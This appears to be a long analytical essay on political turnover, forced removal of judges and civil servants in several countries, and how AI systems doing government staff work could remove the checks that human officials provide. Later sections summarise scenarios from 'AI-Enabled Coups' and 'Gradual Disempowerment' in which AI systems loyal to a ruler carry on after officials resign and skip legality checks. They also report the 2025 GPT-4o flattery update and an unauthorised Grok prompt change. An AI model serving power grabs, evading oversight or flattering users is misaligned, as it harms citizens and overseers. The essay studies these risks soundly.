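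Andrews attacks the book from the right. She argues that complaints about old rulers usually hide another purpose, and her example is Franklin Roosevelt, who objected to the "nine old men" of the Supreme Court because they opposed his programme. She thinks today's elderly are a problem because they are baby boomers, whom she considers harmful at every age, so the country needs to outlast them but doesn't need to change its constitution. Her claim is about cohorts, whereas Moyn's is mostly about age. Fosse and Winship showed that a single survey cannot separate the two, and neither Andrews nor Moyn has evidence that does.

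Critics object that age is the wrong category. Alexander Zaitchik replies in The New Republic's *Don't Blame Old People For American Decline* that most old people are only getting by, and that Moyn blames millions of ordinary retirees along with the powerful octogenarians. Berlatsky (2026) argues in *Are the Elderly Holding America Back?* that treating old age as the central crisis of politics obscures more than it explains.

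This objection is especially strong for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are in their early forties. A campaign to move power from the old to the young would not reduce their power, and might weaken officeholders who could restrain them. Moyn's age limits have public support. Pew found in 2023 that 79 percent of Americans favoured such limits for elected officials in Washington. But Pew also notes that the limits would probably require a constitutional amendment, which would need the approval of the legislators it would remove.

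### Whether age explains inaction on AI

In interviews for *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026), more than two dozen members of Congress and state governors said they had never or rarely used AI. Several hold powerful posts. Roger Wicker, 75, chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, and James Risch, 83, chairs Foreign Relations. Rosa DeLauro, 83, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a primer on AI. Influence in Congress tends to grow with years served, so it passes to newcomers more slowly than seats do.

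The interviews are only weak evidence that generational turnover is to blame, even though many of the politicians are old. Eleven of the politicians who said they did not use AI, barely used it or could not remember using it have an average age of 72. They include the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who is 54, and Governor Andy Beshear of Kentucky, who is 48. The three enthusiasts have an average age of 76, and one of them, Don Beyer, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. The reporters chose whom to name, and probably picked these three because they were surprising, so we can learn little about Congress as a whole from the averages. An age limit of 70 would, however, force out all three enthusiasts.

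Other evidence suggests that age has some effect on familiarity with technology. The news site NOTUS reports that younger lawmakers are often quicker to adopt technology and know more about it. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, a post from an economics blog, reports the results of running the Congressional Record and the text of proposed bills through software that detects AI writing. The software flagged much more text from the House than from the Senate, and the House's younger membership explained only part of the gap. Detection software makes mistakes, and because staff write much of this text, the result reflects AI use by offices more than by the members themselves.

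Rules and party also affect how politicians use AI. Senate offices, regardless of the senator's age, may use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over regulation, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (McDaniel, 2026). Republican campaigns have adopted AI much more readily than Democratic ones, and the Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allows Gemini, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

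Policymakers can also become more familiar with AI without being replaced. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27 percent said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. No congressional election took place between the two surveys. Some staff will have left and the samples may differ, but much of the rise must come from people who started using AI while in their jobs.

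Legislators who don't use AI may still want to regulate it. Frank Pallone, 74, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, doesn't think he has ever used AI and wants Congress to rein it in. He compared it to heroin, which legislators can regulate without having used it. An unnamed Republican senator told Otterbein and colleagues that several other legislators were instinctively hostile to AI because they used it so little. If so, an ageing legislature might regulate AI more harshly than a young one would, and possibly less well.

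A proper test of whether age affects votes on AI bills would compare members of different ages within the same party who had received similar amounts of money from the industry. Nobody seems to have published one. The nearest example is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Technology companies had lobbied for the moratorium. Age cannot explain the result, because senators in their forties and their eighties voted the same way, and party and lobbying do not explain it much better. The vote shows that a Senate with a median age of about 65 could act on AI when its members agreed.

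It was easier, though, to reject a proposal than to write one. Congress did not lack proposals. By August 2026 there were enough active federal bills for Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) to give restrictions on developers and deployers their own section. Party leaders decide which bills reach a vote, and since 2025 AI investors have put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation. The leaders' control and the investors' money look like better explanations than age for why bills stall, although the evidence for them is also circumstantial. Countries with old leaders have regulated AI, too. China issued binding rules for generative AI in 2023, the year Xi Jinping turned 70.

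### Which laws slow turnover delays

Slow turnover delays laws that would restrain AI owners as well as laws that would favour them. Suppose a bill would make AI developers liable for serious harm, and 45 of the 100 senators support it. Under Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome determined opposition. Each election replaces 20 senators, about as many as in the record year of 2026, and 70 percent of the newcomers support the bill. If the senators who leave all come from the original group, support rises by 5 votes per election and reaches 60 after three elections, or six years. If newcomers are as likely to leave as veterans, some of the new supporters leave too, and the bill needs five elections.

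Both waits would end years after 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems to take over AI research. But the bill could pass in a single session if 15 senators changed their minds, as senators did on same-sex marriage, and a serious accident might persuade them.

The same numbers apply to a bill that exempts developers from liability. A company that wanted this exemption would have to persuade the same senators or wait for the same elections, and the moratorium vote shows that it might fail even with a lot of money behind it. Slow turnover is therefore an obstacle for AI owners when they need a new law.

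They often don't need one, and their position may strengthen during the six or ten years in which the liability bill gains a few votes at each election. By the time the bill has 60 supporters, the companies may have more money to oppose it, and the government may depend on their systems.

If the exemption passed first, the delay would protect it. Opponents would need 60 Senate votes to repeal it, along with the House and usually the president. They could go to court instead, but under the 27-year pattern the judges would have joined more than 13 years earlier, on average. Those judges might strike the exemption down, but if they upheld it, opponents would have to wait years for enough vacancies to change the majority.

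## How rulers have replaced officials and judges ahead of time

A government unwilling to wait for vacancies can create them. "Forced turnover" means replacing officials or judges before they would normally leave, through a purge, dismissal or a change to the retirement rules. Laws set retirement ages and terms of office, and governments with large enough majorities have rewritten those laws within months.

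### The officials a new government inherits

A US president can fill about 4,000 posts with people who serve at his pleasure, in a workforce of about 2 million, according to Michigan Public's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). He inherits the rest of the workforce from earlier presidents. About 6 percent of federal employees leave in a typical year, so half of those he inherited would be gone after about eleven years.

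These officials can slow a new government because they know things that ministers don't, such as which computer system pays the pensions and what breaks if it changes. They also have discretion, because no statute settles every case in advance. An official who dislikes an instruction can ask for legal advice, consult widely or leave the file at the bottom of the pile, and to an outsider this looks much like ordinary care. She can also resign and take her knowledge with her. Some of the delay is useful, as when an official warns that a plan is illegal.

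Governments have long tried to get around job protection without changing the law. The Nixon White House gave its appointees a personnel manual that explained how to make a career executive leave by calling him in and telling him, with no witnesses, that he was no longer wanted. During Donald Trump's first term, Interior Secretary Ryan Zinke complained that 30 percent of his department's staff were disloyal, and reassigned scores of its most experienced executives to less desirable posts.

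### Who stays, who leaves and what it costs

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023, *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*) matched the personnel records of US federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration files, which gave them the party of nearly 2 million people. Among political appointees, the share of Democrats was about 80 percent under Democratic presidents and about 30 percent under Republican ones. Among career civil servants, the share differed by about 0.2 percentage points depending on the president's party. Only 6 percent of the matched employees changed party across voter files from 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020, though people may change their views long before they change their registration.

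To find out whether disagreement affects the work, the researchers studied procurement officers, who buy services and construction for the government and whose results are easy to compare. They examined about 1.08 million contracts that 15,187 officers created between 2004 and 2019. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party, because Democrats and Republicans may work in different departments and handle different purchases.

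The average contract ran 18.6 percent over its initial cost. When the president and the officer belonged to opposing parties, the overrun was about 1.1 percentage points higher, or 6 percent more than the average. Nearly all of the effect came from contracts above $25,000, where the officer's effort probably matters more.

Misaligned officers did not seem to get harder contracts or slower promotion. In staff surveys, officials reported making less effort and identifying less with their organisation's mission when the other party held the White House. Spenkuch and colleagues therefore attribute the overruns to low morale, and their results can be explained without sabotage. But the contract data leave out the Defense Department, and buying services differs from making policy. A lawyer who drafts environmental rules has more reason and more opportunity to resist a president than someone who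 hires cleaners.

Officials who disagree with a president could also leave. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) followed 3.5 million employees between 1988 and 2011. Among the roughly 7,000 senior career executives, 9.3 percent left in the first year of a presidency, compared with 7.7 percent in other years, a difference of about 110 departures. Elections had very little effect on departures at lower levels. Employees in the grades just below the executives were slightly more likely to stay in a president's first year, perhaps because they hoped for their bosses' jobs.

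The effect was larger in agencies whose mission clashed with the president's politics. If the president also gave such an agency's work little attention, about 26 percent of its senior executives left over three years that included a change of president, compared with a baseline of about 20 percent. Even in these agencies, three-quarters of senior executives stayed for most of the president's term. From the fourth year on, the clash no longer increased departures.

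Elections hardly change who works in the US civil service below the political appointees, so a president who waits for opponents to leave will find that most of them stay. This is the best argument for letting presidents remove more officials. However, the measured cost of keeping opponents in their jobs is modest, at least in procurement.

### Lowering the retirement age

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. From 1 January 2012, the new constitution and the laws that accompanied it cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. According to *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges* (Halmai, 2017), the change forced out about 274 judges, a tenth of the judiciary. They included 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges and four of the five appeal court presidents.

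Lowering the retirement age from 70 to 62 replaces judges quickly because it brings forward eight years of retirements. If 274 judges were between those ages, about 34 of them would have reached the old limit each year. Without the change, the government would have had to wait until about 2020 for as many vacancies as it got in one year. Parliament had also suspended judicial appointments in June 2011 so that the new administration would fill the posts.

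The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012) records that the Hungarian government said it wanted a uniform retirement age for public servants and a better balance of ages among judges. The losses at the top do not disprove this, because senior posts go to older judges, whom any age limit affects most. The treatment of András Baka, president of the Supreme Court and a critic of the changes, is stronger evidence of a political purpose. He was too young for the new rule to remove him, but the government renamed his court the Curia and ended his term three and a half years early.

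The judges won almost every case, but most did not get their posts back. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the rule lowering judges' retirement age in July 2012, after the judges had already left. The EU court ruled in November that the rule was age discrimination. A law of March 2013 replaced the sudden cut with a gradual reduction to 65 and offered the judges reinstatement or compensation. Halmai reports that 164 sued and all of them won, but only 56 asked to return and did so. Most of the leading posts had already been filled, and the law did not remove the new holders. Baka won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2016, but the court could not give him his job back. Voters gave Fidesz two-thirds majorities in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

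The EU court also noted that young lawyers who took the vacant posts in 2012 and 2013 would hold them for a long time, so the rule would not produce a lasting balance of ages. Forced turnover can therefore slow later turnover. If a government replaces a 65-year-old judge with a 40-year-old, the post may not open again for 25 years, and the winner of the next election will have fewer vacancies to fill than it otherwise would.

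Poland tried the same method in 2018 with a different result. A law that took effect in April lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65. Three months later, 27 of the 72 judges had to leave unless the country's president let them stay. The court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, kept coming to work, arguing that the constitution guaranteed her term until 2020. In October the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the law while it considered the case. Parliament reversed the retirements before the end of the year, and the EU court issued its final judgment against Poland in June 2019.

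The order came less than four months after Poland's judges had to leave. Hungary's judges waited more than six months for a first ruling, which did not automatically restore anyone. Speed is probably one reason Poland's judges got their seats back. But the Polish government also changed the Supreme Court by creating new chambers and letting parliament choose most members of the council that nominates judges. Judges nominated by that council later became a majority of the court. Voters removed the government in October 2023, but presidents from its political camp have since blocked the new government's attempts to undo the appointments.

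On 1 May 2021, its first day in session, El Salvador's new legislature, which was loyal to President Nayib Bukele, dismissed and replaced all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. No independent court remained to object when, at the end of August, the legislature passed a law forcing judges to retire at 60 or after 30 years of service. The law took effect within weeks and covered about a third of the country's roughly 690 judges. One judge who lost his post was investigating the army's 1981 massacre of civilians at El Mozote. Within days of the law's passage, the new constitutional chamber ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which he won in February 2024 with more than 80 percent of the vote.

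### Mexico's elected judges

Mexico put its entire federal judiciary up for election. A September 2024 constitutional amendment ended the terms of sitting judges and originally scheduled elections for about half of the posts in June 2025 and the rest in 2027. It also cut the Supreme Court from eleven justices to nine. The first round covered 881 federal posts, including every Supreme Court seat, and about 13 percent of voters took part. Voting guides that circulated beforehand listed all nine Supreme Court winners.

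Judges and court staff went on strike, and several federal judges ordered a halt to the preparations, but Congress and the president ignored them. In November 2024 seven of the eleven justices were willing to strike down parts of the amendment, one short of the eight needed. Eight of the eleven declined to run for their seats. The new court took office on 1 September 2025, less than a year after the amendment. If justices served the 27-year average assumed earlier for a top court and vacancies came at even intervals, ordinary turnover would have taken about 20 years to replace eight of the eleven.

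Low turnout casts doubt on supporters' argument that the election made a corrupt and remote judiciary answerable to the public. The governing party was also far better able than anyone else to organise votes for candidates most voters had never heard of.

### Job cuts and weaker protection in the United States

Trump's second administration has cut federal jobs and made the remaining ones less secure. Hundreds of thousands of employees have retired, resigned or been removed since January 2025, according to the legal website FindLaw. More than 150,000 of them accepted an offer to resign and receive pay for several more months. The American Institute of Physics reports that science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, as estimated by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, while the number of political appointees across the government grew.

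The reclassification affects fewer officials, but more senior ones. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the civil service, completed a rule for a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. It covers career officials with influence over policy, whom the president may now dismiss at will. They cannot appeal a dismissal to the board that normally hears such cases. The rule's stated justification is "policy resistance," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that disagreement matters only if officials try to thwart the administration's priorities, FedManager reports.

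Agencies had proposed moving about 50,000 positions to at-will employment, but Trump's order of 3 June 2026 moved only about 8,000 employees. This roughly triples the number who serve at will, to about 0.6 percent of the workforce. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) went through the order's 229-page appendix and found 137 moved positions in the White House budget office, which has a staff of 518, but only 81 in the Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000. Many of the jobs concern procurement, personnel and budgets rather than policy. Bednar, a law professor who opposes the change, thinks that moving these jobs gives the president control over the daily work of the officials below them. He also suspects that the administration started small to win a favourable court ruling before expanding the list, and the administration has not ruled out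 an expansion.

A later president would inherit the same power. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues more generally that successors with different aims end up working within the procedures an earlier coalition chose.

American courts have stopped some dismissals but have done little about departures that people agreed to. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE, 2026), a union that has brought more than a dozen of the lawsuits, reports that a judge halted layoffs across many agencies in May 2025 and that most never took place, even though the Supreme Court later lifted the order. In September 2026 judges ruled against a plan to halve the staff of the federal disaster agency and blocked an essay question that asked job applicants how they would advance one of Trump's executive orders. But other judges dismissed the challenges to the resignation offer and to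 the dismantling of the foreign aid agency, USAID. Both appeals were still pending in early October.

Court delays have kept American officials from getting their jobs back, much as they did Hungarian judges. In September 2025 a judge found the mass dismissal of recently hired employees unlawful and ordered agencies to correct the employees' records, but he did not order the agencies to reinstate them, partly because many had found other jobs.

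The administration has also dismissed some officials without following the steps civil service law requires, citing only the president's powers under Article II of the constitution. A full federal appeals court agreed in June to hear a challenge (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October a district judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that such dismissals violate both the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). If higher courts side with the president, job protection could weaken for far more people than the 8,000 on the list.

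### China's retirement of its veterans

Forced turnover can also remove an obstacle to reform. When Deng Xiaoping began to open China's economy at the end of the 1970s, veterans of the revolution held most senior posts. Many had little formal education, and officials had no fixed retirement age. In February 1982 the Communist Party set one of 65 for ministers and provincial leaders and 60 for their deputies. More than a million officials who had joined before 1949 retired by 1986. In the provinces, the average age of leaders fell from about 62 to about 55, and the share with higher education roughly doubled.

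The Chinese Communist Party won veteran officials' consent to retire by letting them keep their full salaries, their housing and often their access to official documents. The most senior could join a Central Advisory Commission, which gave them a title and let them advise the leadership until the party abolished it in 1992. No court or electorate had any say. The younger officials were better qualified to run a market economy, though nobody can separate their contribution to China's growth from that of the reforms themselves.

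The elders kept much of their power as they gave up their posts. In January 1987 they helped force out the party's general secretary, Hu Yaobang, whom they thought too liberal, and in 1989 they backed the removal of his successor, Zhao Ziyang. Deng gave up his last major post, as head of the party's military commission, in November 1989, when he was 85.

### What held these attempts back

Removing officials was usually easier than replacing them. A replacement must be able to do the work and willing to do it as instructed, and few people may meet both conditions. Suppose a finance ministry wants to replace 1,000 tax lawyers. The country has 20,000 qualified ones, 30 percent of them support the government, and 10 percent of those supporters would accept a civil servant's pay. That leaves 600 candidates, so the ministry must fill the other 400 posts with people who are less loyal or less competent,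 or leave them empty.

China faced this shortage most directly, because its universities had barely functioned for much of the Cultural Revolution. The party spent years searching for educated officials in their thirties and forties. El Salvador's law let the Supreme Court keep judges it needed past the new limit, which also gave those judges a reason to please the court. A 2013 Hungarian law let retired judges return as a reserve to cover absences and heavy workloads. In Mexico, the electoral authority tried to annul dozens of election victories because the winners lacked the university grades that the new rules required.

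This evidence is suggestive at best, because no one has measured how many removals governments have abandoned for lack of replacements. Bednar attributes the fall from 50,000 to 8,000 positions in the United States to legal tactics, and a government can reclassify officials without replacing them, so the fall may not be an example of such a shortage.

Lost knowledge is a related limit that tends to show only after people have left. In February 2025 the US Energy Department dismissed employees of the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, then withdrew most of the dismissals within days. Bolton and colleagues give an earlier example from the State Department, whose top sanctions experts were leaving just as Trump's first administration tried to use sanctions against Iran and North Korea. Written records preserve some of what these people know, but a successor may need years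 to learn which parts of the records matter.

Both limits depend on the supply of people. They ease when a country trains more graduates, when officials become easier to persuade or, potentially, when an AI system can do the work instead. Resistance also depends on that supply, though less directly, because a strike or a refusal to sign pressures a government only while it needs the people who refuse. Mexico's judges had little leverage because the amendment had already provided for their replacements.

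A court can reinstate even an official whom the government could easily replace. Whether this works depends on whether the court acts before somebody else has the job, whether the government obeys, and who sits on the court. Poland's government could not choose the judges of the EU court, and it backed down on the retirements. El Salvador's legislature replaced the constitutional judges first and retired other judges four months later.

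## What changes when AI systems do the staff work and give the advice

An AI system that could do officials' work would make it easier to dismiss them. It might also make dismissals unnecessary, because officials cannot delay work they no longer handle.

### One instruction on its way through a ministry

Suppose a minister wants fewer people to receive disability benefit. She lacks the votes for a new statute, but the existing one lets her ministry decide what counts as being unable to work, so she asks for stricter guidance. Analysts estimate how much the new guidance would save and who would lose money. Lawyers advise on whether the statute allows it. Policy officials write the text, 5,000 caseworkers apply it to each claim, and their managers tell the minister how it is going.

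Staff who dislike the change can slow it down at almost every step. Caseworkers have the most discretion, because whether a bad back prevents someone from working is a matter of judgement. A caseworker who thinks the guidance is cruel can keep finding that claimants qualify. If 6 percent of staff leave each year, as in the US civil service, 22 percent of the caseworkers will have left by the end of a four-year term, and some of their replacements will also think the guidance is cruel.

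The table follows the instruction through the ministry, first with AI helping the staff and then with AI in their place.

| Step | How staff can slow it | With AI helping them | With AI in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Ask for more data | Quicker, but analysts still choose the questions | Estimates arrive the same day |
| Legal advice | Stress the risks | Quicker research, but a lawyer still gives the opinion | Depends on how the system treats doubtful cases |
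| Drafting | Soften or delay the text | Officials edit a machine's draft | The text arrives within minutes |
| Case decisions | Judge claims generously | Caseworkers can reject a recommendation | Every claim follows the new guidance at once |
| Reporting | Hold figures back, or leak them | Managers still write the report | The minister can check any file, and few people know enough to leak |
| Appeals and court cases | Staff have little say | No change | No change in how long they take |

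In this invented example, most of the time AI saves is in deciding cases. The minister used to need thousands of people to change how they judged claims, and now she needs one change to the system's instructions. Analysis and drafting took only weeks or months before, so AI saves less time there, though officials lose their chance to argue. Claimants can still appeal and judges can still strike the guidance down, but more people will have lost their benefit by then.

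Installing such a system causes delays of its own. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field evaluation of software that a tax department used to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms the software identified did not exist, but the department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

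### Assistance and replacement

One way to tell whether an AI system is assisting an official or has replaced her is to check whether the work stops when she refuses to do it. An official who is only being assisted can hold up the work until somebody persuades her or finds a colleague to do it. If the work goes on without her, the system has replaced her, even if she still has a desk and a title.

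Bullock and colleagues use an older scheme that sorts government AI by how much discretion it needs. Some systems gather data or make it simpler to use. Others support a decision, for example by predicting which applicants will miss a payment. The rest act on their own, which is recommended only for clear, simple and repetitive decisions. That recommendation dates from when AI systems were narrow. Bullock and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. Such a system could exercise judgement as an "artificial bureaucrat". In their example, one AI agent reads the licensing rules, another checks the case law and a third contacts outsiders for information, and a human administrator approves or rejects the combined recommendation.

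Some researchers expect AI to speed up an existing trend towards system-level bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant and decides the case. In a screen-level one, the official decides at a computer that limits her options. In a system-level one, software decides the cases, and the people who design it hold most of the discretion that caseworkers used to have.

Using AI for staff work can make government fairer. Applicants get the same answer whichever office they visit, and a capable system can consider circumstances that simple rules miss. Bullock and colleagues mention automated tax audits in the United States. The tax agency's software singles out people who claim a credit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough for it to process, and Black single mothers bear much of the burden. A better system could ignore trivial discrepancies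 and examine the complicated returns of the rich.

But unless someone deliberately builds in other people's input, control passes to the few who set the system's goals. Bullock and colleagues consider that incompatible with a free society. They also worry about AI systems enforcing every rule to the letter, since many laws work tolerably only because officials overlook small breaches. In 2022 the US road safety regulator made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do.

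### What governments use, and who still decides

Official records up to late 2026 mostly describe AI assisting people with their work. The US government listed more than 1,000 uses of AI when it began keeping an inventory in 2023, and Bullock and colleagues found that most of them produced data, simplified it or supported decisions. None involved AI agents that completed varied and complex tasks alone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, later found that the uses listed by eleven agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282.

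Access has since spread to whole workforces. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform with Google's Gemini to about 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. In a British government trial, 20,000 civil servants who used Microsoft's Copilot reported saving 26 minutes a day, though a smaller trial at the business department found no firm evidence that such savings raised productivity. American purchasing rules in force since October 2026 cover chatbots, AI-enabled document tools and "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Agencies are therefore buying agentic systems or expect to.

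Several governments require a human to take part in important decisions. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires US agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when AI is the main basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive this. German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but only where a statute permits them and an official would have no discretion. In the benefits example, a German ministry could automate the calculation of a payment but not the judgement about the bad back. Albania appeared to go furthest when it named an AI system as a minister for public tenders in September 2025, but the decree made the prime minister responsible for it.

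An oversight rule doesn't guarantee that a human makes the decision. An official can oversee a system by reading every file, by checking one in a hundred or by waiting for complaints. The inventories count uses of AI, not the share of drafts and recommendations that officials change. Without that share, nobody can tell how much of the work AI has already taken over from officials rather than helped them do.

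### Staff who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most direct argument about what rulers would gain. They point out that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and produce for them. A ruler has to keep earning that cooperation, which spreads power through society. Officials can interpret an order narrowly, refuse it or tell a journalist. If AI systems loyal to the ruler did their work, this check would disappear. The paper's greatest concern is bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

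Staff shortages also restrain governments, many of which have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the people. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent's taxes under existing laws. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems into every department and has them put his directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. When officials resign in protest, the AI systems continue the work.

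Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone intends the outcome. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and staffed the police and the ministries, many more governments might resemble these. Governments would adopt AI to save money, keep up with rival states and get an administration that has no convictions or power base of its own.

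In the milder scenario, democracy continues in form. People vote and politicians sit in parliament, but the politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections still replace the politicians but have little effect on what the state does.

Both arguments are inferences about AI systems more capable than any that existed when the arguments were made. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, though researchers disagree about how much oil itself weakens democracy. The record of human resistance is also mixed. Spenkuch and colleagues found that American procurement officers ran contracts only slightly further over budget under a president of the other party, so the check that AI would remove may be small in routine work.

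Refusal probably matters more when an order is extreme, and it matters partly because it is public. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening. The refusals hardly delayed the dismissal, but they alarmed the public, and within two weeks Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. When an AI system refuses a task, the only record may be a log entry that no outsider reads.

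### The official who signs

Power can also move while every official stays in office. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) separates the right to decide from the practical capacity to govern, and argues that that capacity tends to pass to whoever selects the information and writes the draft.

His clearest case comes from Ming China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself. No single person could answer so many reports from the provinces, so the court came to rely on grand secretaries, who read each report and attached a slip of paper with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve the reply, in red ink, or write a different one. He could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but to reject it he had to work through the matter himself. According to the dynasty's official history, emperors approved what the secretaries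 proposed.

An official who receives drafts from an AI system faces the same imbalance. Suppose she gets 60 a day and needs two hours to check one properly, by reading the file and looking up the law. If she checks three in an eight-hour day, she has about two minutes for each of the other 57. She may expect that nobody will blame her for accepting the system's recommendation, but that she alone will be blamed if she overrules it and is wrong. The system's fluent writing also hides errors that clumsy software would reveal.

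The order in which information arrives matters too. In Tang China, the eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor gradually gained the power to decide which he saw first. If a report of famine reached him only after he had approved a military campaign, it could not influence that decision. An AI system that searches a ministry's files likewise ranks documents by relevance and shows the minister only the first few.

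Niu takes his main modern example from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used software to identify possible fraud among parents who claimed childcare benefit. The software treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could review individual files, but in practice a family labelled a risk was presumed guilty and could hardly overcome that presumption. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called the result an unprecedented injustice. Harsh rules and political pressure to fight fraud also contributed.

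Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. He suggests that such governments absorb failures internally before outsiders notice. But they may also have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents is consistent with either explanation. The historical cases support his argument better, though he chose them to illustrate a mechanism and they cannot show how common it is.

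An AI drafting system does not age or fall out with its colleagues, and for turnover this is the important difference between it and the grand secretaries. The secretaries grew old, quarrelled and lost favour, and an emperor who distrusted one could appoint another with different views.

### A new staff in a day

An AI system can change much faster than a human staff. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that its developer sets through training, and on standing instructions that the developer or the customer writes in plain language. A company that runs the model on its own computers can replace the numbers or edit the instructions, and every conversation that starts afterwards uses the new version. For a ministry that uses the model for most of its drafting, this is like replacing all its advisers overnight with people who were trained differently.

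On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update unintentionally made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Some testers had sensed that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the measurements looked good and the company released it. It began restoring the old version on 28 April.

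The following month, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke its rules. Neither case involved a government's own system, and both companies undid the changes within days. But the cases show that a widely used adviser can change quickly, whether through an error or through the actions of one person with access.

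Human staffs change gradually and unevenly. When 6 percent leave in a year, the other 94 percent remember how things were done and can tell the newcomers, or a reporter. They also differ from one another. Imagine that 100 officials each handle part of an unlawful order, and that each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 percent

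If 100 copies of one model do the work and all respond alike, the chance of a leak stays at 5 percent. The true gap between officials and copies would be smaller, because officials influence one another and copies respond differently to different files. But replacing many people with one model still removes much of the variety that makes secrets hard to keep.

Contracts can slow updates down. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's buying, has a new clause for AI contracts that took effect on 19 October 2026. It overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the Wiley alert. Suppliers must report a change within seven days if it materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run its own automated tests and suspend use of a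 model at any time. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy the clause's combination of notice of changes, access to the successor model and testing by the customer. An earlier draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), asked suppliers to make reasonable efforts to offer a major new version alongside the old one for 30 days before the switch, and a minor one for 15.

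These terms make it harder to replace a model silently, but a supplier could still release a changed model, start withdrawing it before the seven days are up, and report it afterwards. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering model within three days of releasing it. The notice rule also covers only changes that make a model worse in a few respects. A model whose advice came to favour private contractors over public agencies might still pass every test of accuracy. In June, GSA asked for comments on whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models, where a change could covertly affect the government's decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An American owner would have the same technical ability to make such a change.

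The clause protects the government from its suppliers, but it gives the public no protection from the government. Officials choose what the tests measure, so a new administration could test for agreement with its own policies and suspend a model that did badly. It could then change the advice in every department long before it had filled its political posts. If the company controls the updates, AI owners gain influence over public decisions. If an agency runs a model on its own computers, for example one with published weights, the agency's leaders and technical staff gain that influence instead.

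### When the next government inherits the system

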